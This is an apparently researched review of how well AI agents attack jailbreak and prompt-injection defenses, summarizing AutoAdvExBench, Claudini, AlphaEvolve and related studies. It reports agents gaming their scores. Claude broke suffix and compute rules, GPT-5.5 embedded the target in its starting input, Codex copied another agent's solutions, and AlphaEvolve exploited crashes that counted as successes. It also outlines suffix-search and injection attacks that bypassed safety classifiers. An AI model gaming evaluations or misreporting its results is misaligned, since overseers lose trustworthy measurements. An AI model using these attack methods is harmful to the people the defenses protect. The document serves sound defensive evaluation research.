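# Can language model agents do reliable adversarial research on AI safety defenses?

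## What has to be shown before a defense is called broken or robust?

Safety defenses are measures that keep people from misusing or manipulating an AI model. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and others are added around it, such as filters on its inputs or outputs. Adversarial research tests these defenses by attacking them. AI agents now design the attacks, run the experiments and write up the results, work that only human specialists used to do. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to write code, run experiments and act on the results. The software that supplies its tools, instructions and memory is called its scaffold.

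Attacks on language models mostly take two forms. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, and the attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's instructions.

### The parts of an attack experiment

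*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, has all the usual parts of an attack experiment. It begins with a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can do and wants to achieve, and what resources it may use. In this black-box setting, the attacker sends a single text prompt and sees only the reply, whereas a white-box attacker can also inspect the model's internals. The targets are eight models whose weights are public. The test cases are 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and the reported results cover eleven known jailbreak techniques. A judge, here a group of language models that the researchers checked against human ratings, decides whether each reply counts as unsafe. The attacker's budget is small, since no attack may adapt over several turns.

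The researchers also sent every request without a jailbreak. The models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of these plain requests and to 18.65% of those disguised by a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks raised the rate by about 7.6 percentage points. Without this baseline, a reader would blame the jailbreaks for failures that occur anyway. These figures are averages, and three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies with a jailbreak than without one. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell whether those models are robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

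Researchers usually summarize results with the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated counting rule. If a researcher disguises 100 harmful requests with the same jailbreak, sends each one once, and gets real help with 20 of them, the attack success rate is 20%.

The attack success rate can change a lot even when the attack and the model stay the same. One cause is the counting rule. The rate rises if the researcher sends each request many times and counts it as a success when any reply is harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98).

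The judge is another cause. If it recognizes 90% of the real successes in the example and wrongly flags 10% of the failures, it will report 18 + 8 = 26 successes where there were 20. In general,

reported rate = (true-positive rate × true success rate) + (false-positive rate × true failure rate).

A judge's error rates can also differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attackers beat each of two systems exactly half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge overcounts successful attacks on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the first appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%.

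Real judges may do worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human ratings of replies from attacked models and found them on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard to score because it held only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the easy cases of plain refusals. But success counts are made up of flagged replies, and the study found that many attacks owe part of their reported success to harmless replies that a judge wrongly flagged.

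Researchers also disagree on what a judge should look for. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, others count only a real attempt at an answer, and others count only an answer that serves the harmful purpose.

### Why breaking a defense is easier to prove than robustness

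A researcher can show that a defense is broken with one successful attack, but to show that it is robust, they would have to rule out every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states this asymmetry, and most of what follows about agents depends on it.

A second person can check a claimed break by rerunning the attack on the same defense, confirming that it stays within the threat model, and reading the output. The result counts whether the attack came from careful reasoning, a lucky guess or an agent with muddled notes. A model's replies vary at random, so one replay may not be enough, and a break holds only for the version and threat model that the researcher tested. The evidence needed also depends on what the defender claimed. One successful attack refutes "this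 never happens", but refuting a claim of 90% accuracy under attack requires a measured rate.

Robustness claims have no such check. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that testing can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a typical robustness claim. It tested nine defense setups with over 20,000 attacks from an agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The agent eventually broke every setup that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. That is good evidence that the filter stops this attacker. How much it shows about a different attacker depends on how strong and varied the 15,000 attacks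 were, and only partly on their number, which is a statistical question for any null result (the finding that an attack or a search for attacks did not succeed).

Two approaches partly avoid the problem. The first is to prove a mathematical guarantee, as certified defenses for image classifiers do, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) the guarantee typically covers only changes smaller than those a person would fail to notice. The second is to design the system so that planted instructions cannot add steps. CaMeL and similar systems do this by having the model fix its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues did not test such systems because the design would make the attack fail in most of their scenarios. They add that these designs suit a limited set of tasks and make the system noticeably less useful.

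### How human researchers got it wrong

The history starts with image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after changes too slight to see. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. White-box attackers find such changes by following the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof of it. Seven only obfuscated the gradient by making it missing, random or numerically useless. Standard attacks then failed, and the defenses' designers mistook this for robustness, although adversarial examples still existed. With attacks that approximated the missing gradients or averaged over the randomness, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

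One of the six defenses resized and padded each image at random. The paper proposing it had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tested. The new attack reduced that accuracy to zero. The two defenses that survived both trained the classifier on attacked images, and the claims made for them were modest. The better one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

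The remedy was the adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still got past thirteen more published defenses whose own evaluations had included adaptive attacks. The paper concluded that such attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the defense at hand. That conclusion was reasonable in 2020, and capable agents now put it to the test.

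Researchers working on language models then repeated the mistake. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their own success rates were above 90% for most of the twelve. The original evaluations had often reused a fixed list of old attacks. The new ones used gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model kept rewriting its best attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rate against one defense rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Against another, MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave the attacking model a description of how MELON works. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had been wrongly scored as successes.

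"Bypassed" covers a range of success rates. The search attack did less well when the model behind the defense was GPT-5 Mini, succeeding 47% to 81% of the time depending on the defense. The researchers expected a larger budget to close the gap, but did not show that it would.

A side result shows that a failed search does not establish that a defense is robust. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. Relying on the search alone would have meant wrongly calling about three in ten scenarios safe. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, since many people attacked each scenario and the search had a single run. By 2026 the lesson had become a norm, at least in principle, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for any credible safety claim about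 a language model.

### Why language models make the problem harder

Better habits may not be enough. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move from image classifiers to language models made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The older problem of attacking image classifiers was precisely defined: an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. It still remained largely unsolved after a decade of work. For jailbreaks, "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker may type anything. It is also unclear which attacks should count, since a model that repeats harmful text the user supplied provides no new information.

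Strong attacks are harder to find for language models because text is made of discrete tokens, which makes gradients a poor guide. People were still finding stronger attacks than automated methods could, so defenders could not reliably generate the worst-case attack and test against it.

Evaluation is less reliable because it depends on fallible judges, and because companies update their models without notice, which prevents other researchers from reproducing results. A defense must also keep the model useful, since a model could be perfectly safe by refusing every request. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, gives an extreme example of the problem with judges, in which a defense could run the judge internally and block whatever it flags. The experiment would then score that defense as perfectly safe, no matter how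 many harmful outputs the judge missed.

Rando and colleagues also respond to researchers who think jailbreaks are the simpler problem because a model need only avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They accept that newer models may be harder to break with the average attack, but they see little improvement against the worst attack, which is what matters when a single success could do serious damage.

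Their case is strongest for jailbreaks. It is weaker for prompt injection, where the goal is often concrete, such as getting the model to send an email, and a program can check whether it was met. Their point about automated attacks may also become outdated soon, because it rests on tools that predate today's agents. A better attacker would make attacks easier to find, but it wouldn't settle what counts as harm or make a judge accurate.

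### What an agent may do, and what it may claim

An agent can take on three separate tasks in this research. It can design an attack, which is the main challenge in AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark of published image defenses for agents to break. It can run the experiment by building the code, sending the test cases and scoring the replies. It can also report the results. An agent that does one task well may still fail at another. For example, it might design a clever attack but implement it with faulty code, or run a sound experiment but put the wrong numbers in a table. In autoresearch, an agent proposes a method, codes it, has it scored and tries again with no human in between. This creates a risk that the agent will game the score by raising the measured number without achieving what it is supposed to measure.

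What a reader needs from the agent depends on the claim.

**"This defense breaks."** The reader needs the attack itself and a successful replay. A poor write-up does little harm here.

To show that one attack is stronger than another, researchers must test both with the same threat model, test cases, budget and counting rule, and with a judge that errs equally on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for another, but the first had 392 replies per request in which to succeed and the second had only one. They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success, not far below the 88% that a large study, using a slightly different judge, had reported for its best jailbreak. If an agent developed the winning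 attack, the comparison should also use held-out test cases, which the agent never saw while it worked.

When an agent reports that a defense held, the reader has to trust the agent on nearly everything: that the attacks were strong, that the code worked, and that the report includes every run. It helps to have provenance, a record of which run, data and code produced each number, and an auditor, a person or program that compares the report with the work behind it. The experiment also needs a positive control, a target known to be breakable, to show that the attack and the scoring work. Athalye and colleagues proposed a similar check for image attacks. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so if the attack still fails, the attack is faulty.

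## Can agents break defenses that other researchers have published?

By mid-2025, the best combination of agents could break about a third of the published image defenses they were tested on, and most of the simpler defenses used as teaching exercises. These results come from Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether agents can break other people's defenses on their own. Two members of the team, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had co-written the 2020 paper that concluded such attacks could not be automated.

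### What the benchmark asks of an agent

Many security benchmarks use proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, in which someone has planted a flaw for the contestant to find, so it is hard to know what a good score means for real work. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose a task that specialists in machine learning security regularly do, so that an agent that did it well would be immediately useful. They also wanted a task that tools had not already automated. For many common software flaws, toolkits such as Metasploit include ready-made attacks, and a language model adds little.

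The benchmark has two sets of defenses. The real set has 51 implementations from 46 research papers dated 2015 to 2024. The researchers looked for variety, leaving out slight variations on the same idea, and some of the original designers helped them get the code to run correctly. The exercise set has 24 defenses from a self-study course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin published in 2020. These are clean reimplementations that a student can analyze easily.

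For each defense, the agent has access to the paper, the source code, a working function that runs the defended classifier, and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images, changing each pixel by no more than a set limit, and it may use any method and any amount of computing time. Giving the agent the paper did not help and sometimes made it do worse. Agents usually got stuck before the ideas in the paper would have mattered.

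A defense counts as broken if the classifier it protects is less than half as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. The percentages below are shares of defenses broken, not attack success rates. The halving rule is blunt, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet got no credit for cutting one defense's accuracy from 85% to 48%. But most of its successes were clear, and at least eight of the eleven real defenses it broke ended up below 10% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting every defense's accuracy under attack and using a single number only when necessary.

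### The scores in the two versions

*AutoAdvExBench* has two sets of published results. The March 2025 preprint compared individual agents. The version presented in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, added the newer model Claude Opus 4 and an ensemble, which pools several agents.

| Version | Agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
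| Preprint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| ICML | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| ICML | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| ICML | Best ensemble | 87% | 37% |

The preprint reports the 13% inconsistently. Its text equates 13% with 6 of 51 defenses, which is nearer 12%, but a figure caption lists 9 of 51, or 17%, for the same model. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with 75%.

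An ensemble can succeed where any one of its members would fail, so the rise from 21% to 37% doesn't measure the progress of a single agent over four months. In the preprint, at least one agent broke 20 of the 24 exercises (83%) and 14 of the 51 real defenses (27%), which is the closest comparison to the ensemble's result.

### Where the agents got stuck

The agents needed a scaffold built for this task. When the researchers gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the paper and the code and simply asked for an attack, the models broke nothing, even with eight attempts per defense. Letting each model run its code and correct its errors up to 30 times raised the best count to three. Adapting general-purpose coding agents did not help much either. The researchers then wrote a scaffold that leads the agent through the steps a human attacker would take:

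1. Get the defense running as a function that takes an image, as an array of numbers, and returns a probability for each label.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that the agent can compute a gradient.
3. Change each image by one step along the gradient, to check that this direction leads toward mistakes.
4. Repeat with many small steps to produce the final images.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single agent on real defenses in the preprint, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it had attacked anything. The counts for the middle steps are partly a matter of judgment, because there is no exact test for whether a gradient is useful.

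When the agent failed at the first step, it was usually because the defense altered the image with complicated ordinary Python code that the agent could not turn into array operations. For some defenses that use randomness, the agent wrote a correct version but did not realize it was correct, because the outputs did not match exactly from one run to the next.

Most failures at the second step occurred when a defense contained an operation with no gradient and no obvious substitute. At the third step, agents failed because the gradients existed but were useless. In one case, the agent wrapped the whole troublesome operation in a block and wrote a custom gradient for it that just returned the sum of the image's pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was unrelated to how the classifier made its decisions.

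The few remaining failures came from obfuscated gradients, a problem that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018 along with ways around it. The agent could follow the gradient, but this did not produce an adversarial example, and the agent never found the right fix. A specialist would help most at this stage, but most of the agent's attempts ended before reaching it.

More reasoning did not improve results. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, generally did worse than the Claude models, and so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. The success rate also fell when o3-mini reviewed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work after every five actions and gave advice. Earlier research had found that reasoning models need quite different scaffolds, so a poor match between model and scaffold may partly explain these scores. The successes are also limited evidence that the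 agents can work autonomously, because humans had already supplied the plan in the scaffold.

### Why exercises predicted so little

Exercise scores predicted performance on real code poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. In the preprint, GPT-4o broke at most three of the 24 exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18, but on the real set GPT-4o broke five defenses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six.

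The reversal between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet is weaker evidence. The older model broke five more exercises than the newer one but five fewer real defenses, and either difference could be due to chance. The 24 exercises may also be fewer than 24 separate tests. All but two have exactly the same starting accuracy as another exercise, which suggests that most come in pairs that test two versions of the same defense.

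Carlini and colleagues' main explanation is that research code isn't written to be easy to analyze. The weakness may be buried in a thousand unrelated lines, and the agent has to get the whole program running before it can start looking. A clean exercise removes most of that work, so it mainly tests whether the agent can recognize a flaw and apply a standard attack. A real defense also tests whether the agent can repair and rewrite someone else's software.

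Old software made this worse. Sixteen of the defenses used the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that this version does not have and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. But the old software can explain only part of the gap. Even if all sixteen defenses were in the real set, leaving them out would raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on that set to only 6 of 35, or 17%.

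Another likely reason is that some of the real defenses partly work. The course exercises were designed to be solved, whereas the research set includes several defenses that train the classifier on attacked images, the approach that held up best in 2018. The better of the two defenses that withstood the attacks by Athalye and colleagues kept just over half of its accuracy, so their attack on it would have counted as a failure under the halving rule. The right comparison for the scores on real defenses is therefore a human expert's score under the same rule, which is probably well below 100%.

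The real set may have been easier for the agents because the models had seen some of the attacks in training. In a 2020 paper, Tramèr and colleagues had already published attacks on two of the defenses that agents broke, Mixup Inference and k-Winners-Take-All. But they also broke EMPIR and a defense based on error-correcting codes in that paper, and none of the preprint's agents broke either. A published attack was evidently not enough when the agent could not get the code to work.

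### What a checked success shows

The benchmark gives strong evidence of what agents can break because the agents do not grade their own work. Scoring counts how many of the 1,000 images fool the classifier within the allowed changes, which requires no judge model. An agent therefore cannot raise its score by misunderstanding or overstating its result.

The ensemble's score depends on this outside test. When several agents attack the same defense and one succeeds, the test shows which one. Without it, a researcher would have to work out which of the agents' conflicting claims was true. The 37% is therefore the success rate of agents combined with a reliable test, not the share of their claimed breaks that would be correct.

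For the same reason, the scores do not measure whether an agent can tell when it has succeeded or accurately report what it did. The failures give some reason to doubt that it can. With the randomized defenses, the agent did not recognize that its own code was correct, and the invented gradient met the formal requirement of a step without serving the step's purpose. An agent working without outside checks could make the same mistakes and base its later work on them.

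Even a modest success rate is useful when attempts are cheap and successes are easy to confirm. In the preprint, attacking a defense cost between $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1. At that price, designers could run an agent against every draft of a defense before publishing it. A successful attack would save them from making a false claim, though a failed one would be much less informative.

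### Other defenses and newer models

Image defenses may be unusually hard for agents to attack, because the attack depends on a chain of gradient calculations. A prompt injection is ordinary text, so an agent that understands a defense can try to write one directly. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025) used coding assistants such as Claude Code to attack DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT, three published defenses against prompt injection. The assistants read each defense's code, found its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks to exploit them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. The result fits what Nasr and colleagues found with MELON, and it suggests that agents can read a defense's code and write an adaptive attack against it, at least when the attack is text. But three defenses are a small sample, and the 50–60% figure reflects the best results, not typical ones.

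No AutoAdvExBench scores for 2026 models appear to be public, so it is unknown how many of the benchmark's real defenses today's agents would break. The newest model in the agent logs that Carlini has posted as *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the ICML results add Opus 4. Agents have since become much better at programming, which should help most with the early steps, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the most defenses.

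The closest 2026 evidence comes from a more clearly specified task. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a trained model that makes predictions about patients, a dataset, and written instructions for three attacks and a test of how well the model's stated probabilities match reality. The agents had to write all the code, combine the four results into one security score, and submit a report within 40 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 of their runs. The older GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18, and its failures included an arithmetic error in the combined score and an empty submission file.

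So some current agents can reliably carry out standard attacks when the instructions are complete. The agents in AutoAdvExBench had trouble making sense of research code and working out why an attack was failing, and Eniolade's agents did not have to do either.

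## Can agents invent stronger attacks, and do the gains hold up?

Agents can write attack algorithms that outperform published ones, mostly by combining and retuning ideas from them. The gains carried over to new test cases and to a hardened model the agents had never worked on. But the agents also produced high scores that didn't reflect stronger attacks, and researchers needed held-out tests and close attention to distinguish these from real gains.

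Most of the evidence comes from *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), first posted in March 2026 and revised in November. The figures here are from the revision. In *Claudini*, an agent has to write a general algorithm that can search for a working attack on whatever model and request it is given, whereas agents in AutoAdvExBench had to break one defense at a time.

### How the loop works

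The algorithms are white-box attacks. They add a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the model's input and keep changing the suffix until the model produces the attacker's target text. GCG, a widely used algorithm from 2023, uses gradients to find promising token swaps, tests many of them and keeps the best.

A number called the loss measures how close a suffix has come to working:

loss(x) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

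Here x is the suffix, t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the target text, and p is the probability the model gives each target token after reading everything before it. A loss of 0 would mean the model is certain to produce the target. At a loss of 0.12 the typical probability per token is about 89%, and at 2.12 it is about 12%.

The agent starts with the code and scores of 33 earlier methods, published between 2019 and 2026. It then repeats the same steps:

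1. It reads its own log, the earlier methods and their scores.
2. It proposes a new method and writes the code.
3. It runs a script that gives every method the same amount of computing and returns the loss.
4. It inspects the result, saves the code, and notes the main idea and what to try next.

Panfilov and colleagues ran the agents on ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, with five graphics processors per run. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours.

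### Results against two defended models

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether content breaks a policy. Claude developed its attacks directly against this model. An attack succeeded if the safeguard skipped its reasoning and classified a request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as harmless. On 40 held-out requests, the best agent-written method succeeded on 32 (80%) and the best existing method on 19 (47.5%). A successful attack only gets a request past the safeguard, and the attacker would still need the model behind it to answer.

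The paper gives conflicting figures for a second method, the best from the first of two runs. The main results list 75%, but an appendix lists 40%, which is apparently left over from an earlier version.

The second target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained to ignore instructions planted in untrusted material. It was a harder test of whether the gains generalize, because the agents had developed their methods on smaller, unrelated models. In that earlier work, the attacks had tried to make the models output random strings of tokens, so the agents could not have learned tricks specific to prompt injection. The researchers tested the finished methods on 50 held-out user instructions, each paired with a document containing an injection. An attack succeeded if the model printed one fixed word instead of doing what the user asked. The best methods from two of the agents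 succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best existing method after automated tuning.

Those rates may overstate the danger in practice. The attacks are sequences of tokens, but a real injection arrives as text, and some of the sequences would change when converted to text and back. The researchers also ran both target models in a compressed form, and every attack needs access to the model's internals.

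The advantage also varies a lot between models. Panfilov and colleagues tested the methods on new random targets for five small models, two of which the agents had not used. The best agent-written methods had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned existing method. But on Llama 2, an existing method with its default settings beat every Claude-written method tested. On Gemma 2, the smallest model, the existing method ADC also beat Claude's best method, with a loss of 0.27 compared with 0.67. Meta-SecAlign belongs to the Llama 3 family, where the agents' lead was large, so their perfect score against it may not be typical. Someone testing a defense should still run the older attacks.

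The comparison with "all 33 methods" is also limited because nine of them had parts designed specifically for jailbreaking, and the researchers removed most of these parts to compare the search algorithms alone. They warn that a method that ranks low here may work well in the setting it was built for.

### Where the gains came from

To check whether the published attacks were just badly tuned, Panfilov and colleagues tuned 25 existing methods with Optuna, a program that automatically searches for good settings. Optuna got 100 trials for each method, while each agent could run 100 experiments in total. The table shows the results for random targets on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using the version of each agent's method with the lowest training loss. It leaves out a GPT-5.5 version that exploited a shortcut.

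| Source of the method | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best existing method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Tuning alone cut the training loss of the best existing method by more than half, so the skeptic is partly right. When a new attack beats an untuned one, the reason may be the untuned attack's poor settings, and Panfilov and colleagues urge researchers to tune the methods they compare against.

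But tuning does not explain the results of Claude and Kimi, which did far better than the tuned method on both training and held-out targets. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than the tuned method, and GLM-5.1 did worse. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, GPT-5.5's best legitimate method succeeded in 46 of 50 cases (92%), compared with 41 for the tuned method, a difference that could be due to chance. How well autoresearch works therefore depends heavily on which model does the research.

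Claude and Kimi mostly combined existing ideas. In separate runs, they arrived at the same algorithm, with different values for three settings. It combines ADC with a gradient-rescaling method from another attack. ADC starts with a blend of possible tokens at each position and gradually narrows it to one. On held-out targets for Qwen2.5-7B, ADC had a loss of 8.62 by itself and 5.24 after Optuna tuned its settings, while the agents' versions of the combined algorithm had losses between 0.24 and 0.41. Optuna could not have found this combination because it changes a method's settings but not its code.

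The library of earlier methods mattered even more than the tuning. When the researchers removed it and gave an agent only GCG to start from, the best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. That is worse than the 1.70 Optuna reached by tuning an existing method. The agents' main strength was therefore picking and combining useful parts of years of human work and testing the result quickly.

Most versions the agents wrote only changed settings. The new ideas were mainly ways to escape dead ends, such as changing a few tokens at random when the search stalls. These additions did not help in Claude's random-target run, where the best version that used them had a loss of 0.37. But the strongest method from the second run against the safeguard included regular random changes of this kind.

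Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They call their result a lower bound on what research agents can do, partly because the scaffold made the agents run a complete attack to test each idea. A human researcher would try half-formed ideas, look at individual failures and build intuition about the model. This is a good reason to expect stronger results from a better scaffold. But the results also depended on people supplying the library and stepping in when an agent went wrong, so they are weaker evidence of what an agent would achieve on its own.

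### High scores for the wrong reasons

Claude's first run against the safeguard produced 189 versions. By about version 95, it had run out of real improvements and began gaming the score. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one. Reusing suffixes gets around the compute limit because each run benefits from the computing done in earlier runs.

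The best legitimate version had a training loss of 1.19, and the gamed versions cut this to 0.03, which raised the typical probability of each target token from about 30% to 97%. The gamed versions did not work on new targets in the held-out test, so reporting only the training loss would have made them look like a huge advance when they were not. About half of the run was spent on the gamed versions.

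Rules only partly prevent this. The agent instructions released with the paper forbid changing the suffix length or the compute budget, but they do not mention lucky starting points or reused suffixes.

GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex software, found a trick that the held-out test did not catch. Within eight attempts, it put the random target itself into the starting input, which was possible because the suffix was longer than the target. This lowered the loss without a better search algorithm. The trick's training loss of 0.09 was lower than Claude's 0.12, which would have made it the best method in the study by training score. Because the trick works on any random target, it also did well on the held-out test, with an even lower loss of 0.04.

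Catching this trick took human judgment. The researchers told the agent to stop using it and excluded that version from the main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, where the task was different, that version did worse than the best tuned existing method. Testing on new cases of the same kind can show that a method has memorized its training cases, but not that it exploits a loophole all the cases share. To find such a loophole, someone has to read the code or try the method on another task.

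A third incident would have misled readers about where a method came from. In one of the runs that began with only GCG, Codex noticed that a Claude run was competing for the same processors, looked at Claude's latest solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run, rewound the conversation to before this happened and continued. The borrowed methods were real improvements, so they might have scored well on every test. A report based on the scores would then have credited Codex with finding them without the library, which would have invalidated the comparison that showed how much the library matters.

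*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also shows that scores from the search can hide a large loss of quality. It describes an autoresearch loop that attacks the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The attacking agent must write down why an attack should work before designing it, and it keeps only the explanations that repeated tests confirm. Every ten rounds, a separate critic looks for gaming, gaps and weak hypotheses. When the researchers removed the critic, the attack success rate during the search barely changed, from 74.00% to 72.46%. But on held-out cases, where the agent had one attempt and no feedback, the success rate fell by 17.78 percentage points.

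### Google's experience with AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind ran into similar problems with a different system, AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) applied it to both a defense and an attack.

The defense was a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal signals, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes need little extra compute because the model already computes those signals. Starting from an existing design, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 alternatives and closed about half of the gap in test error between that design and a perfect probe.

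The gain looked smaller in the paper's final comparison, which weighted the types of error differently. The evolved probe had an error of 2.53%, against 3.53% for the original design, a reduction of 28%. Like the other new designs, the evolved probe was trained only on short texts. The best new design by people had an error of 2.50%, statistically indistinguishable from AlphaEvolve's. The original design did slightly better than both, at 2.38%, when the team also trained it on long texts, but this made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the search's early progress came from luck, because a probe's score depends partly on its random starting values and a search that keeps the highest scorers also keeps the luckiest. They reduced the problem by testing each design with several starting values. AlphaEvolve had also arrived independently at one of the team's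 own ideas, judging a long text by its most suspicious parts instead of an average.

AlphaEvolve improved the instructions given to a model that disguises harmful requests as stories, raising the attack success rate from 20% to 26%. An attack counted only if it got past the monitor and the reply was at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request, so a disguise that made the request harmless would not count. The paper does not say whether the 26% was measured on requests that AlphaEvolve had not optimized against.

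In early runs, AlphaEvolve raised its score by making some jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing reply as a success. A report based on those scores would have described a better jailbreak even though the safeguard had not failed. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by counting missing replies as failures.

They recommend starting with a short run, comparing its scores with measures the system isn't optimizing, and finding out why the two differ before starting a longer run. Surprising failures were common, and building a reliable test took a lot of work. So some of the human effort moves from designing attacks to designing the scoring.

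The team also found that feedback did not make the attack stronger. They let the attacking model revise its attempt over several turns, telling it each time whether it had got past the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. Repeating the first attempt the same number of times without feedback worked better, even after AlphaEvolve had improved the instructions. An attacker that seems to learn from its mistakes may just be getting more tries, so any claim that adaptation helps should be tested against the same number of attempts without feedback.

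### Should every defense have to survive autoresearch?

Panfilov and colleagues propose that withstanding autoresearch should be the minimum requirement for a new defense, and argue that claims of robustness are not credible if the defense fails. Designing an adaptive attack by hand takes time and skill, but agents make it much easier, so designers have little excuse for testing only against a fixed list of attacks.

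Several members of the team later applied this standard to their own defense. The defense, described in *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), labels each input token as trusted or untrusted and controls how much each part of the model attends to the untrusted ones, so that the model can read a web page without following instructions in it. To test the defense, they had GPT-5.6-Sol adapt the best attack from the earlier project over 50 rounds, using six development examples. They then ran the resulting attack on 200 other cases from two benchmarks.

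On both benchmarks, the attack reached a 50% success rate against the defended model, so the defense failed the test if the pass-or-fail rule is read literally. But the attack needed 2.6 to 3.6 times as much compute to reach that rate as it did against the same model undefended or with SecAlign training. A pass-or-fail rule doesn't capture that the defense made attacks harder without stopping them.

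The results were very different for a black-box attacker. Shilov and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, and its best success rate was 97% against the undefended model, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against the new defense. The minimum bar therefore has to specify a threat model, because someone who runs a model on private servers may care most about the 10%, while someone who publishes the model's weights has to worry about the white-box result.

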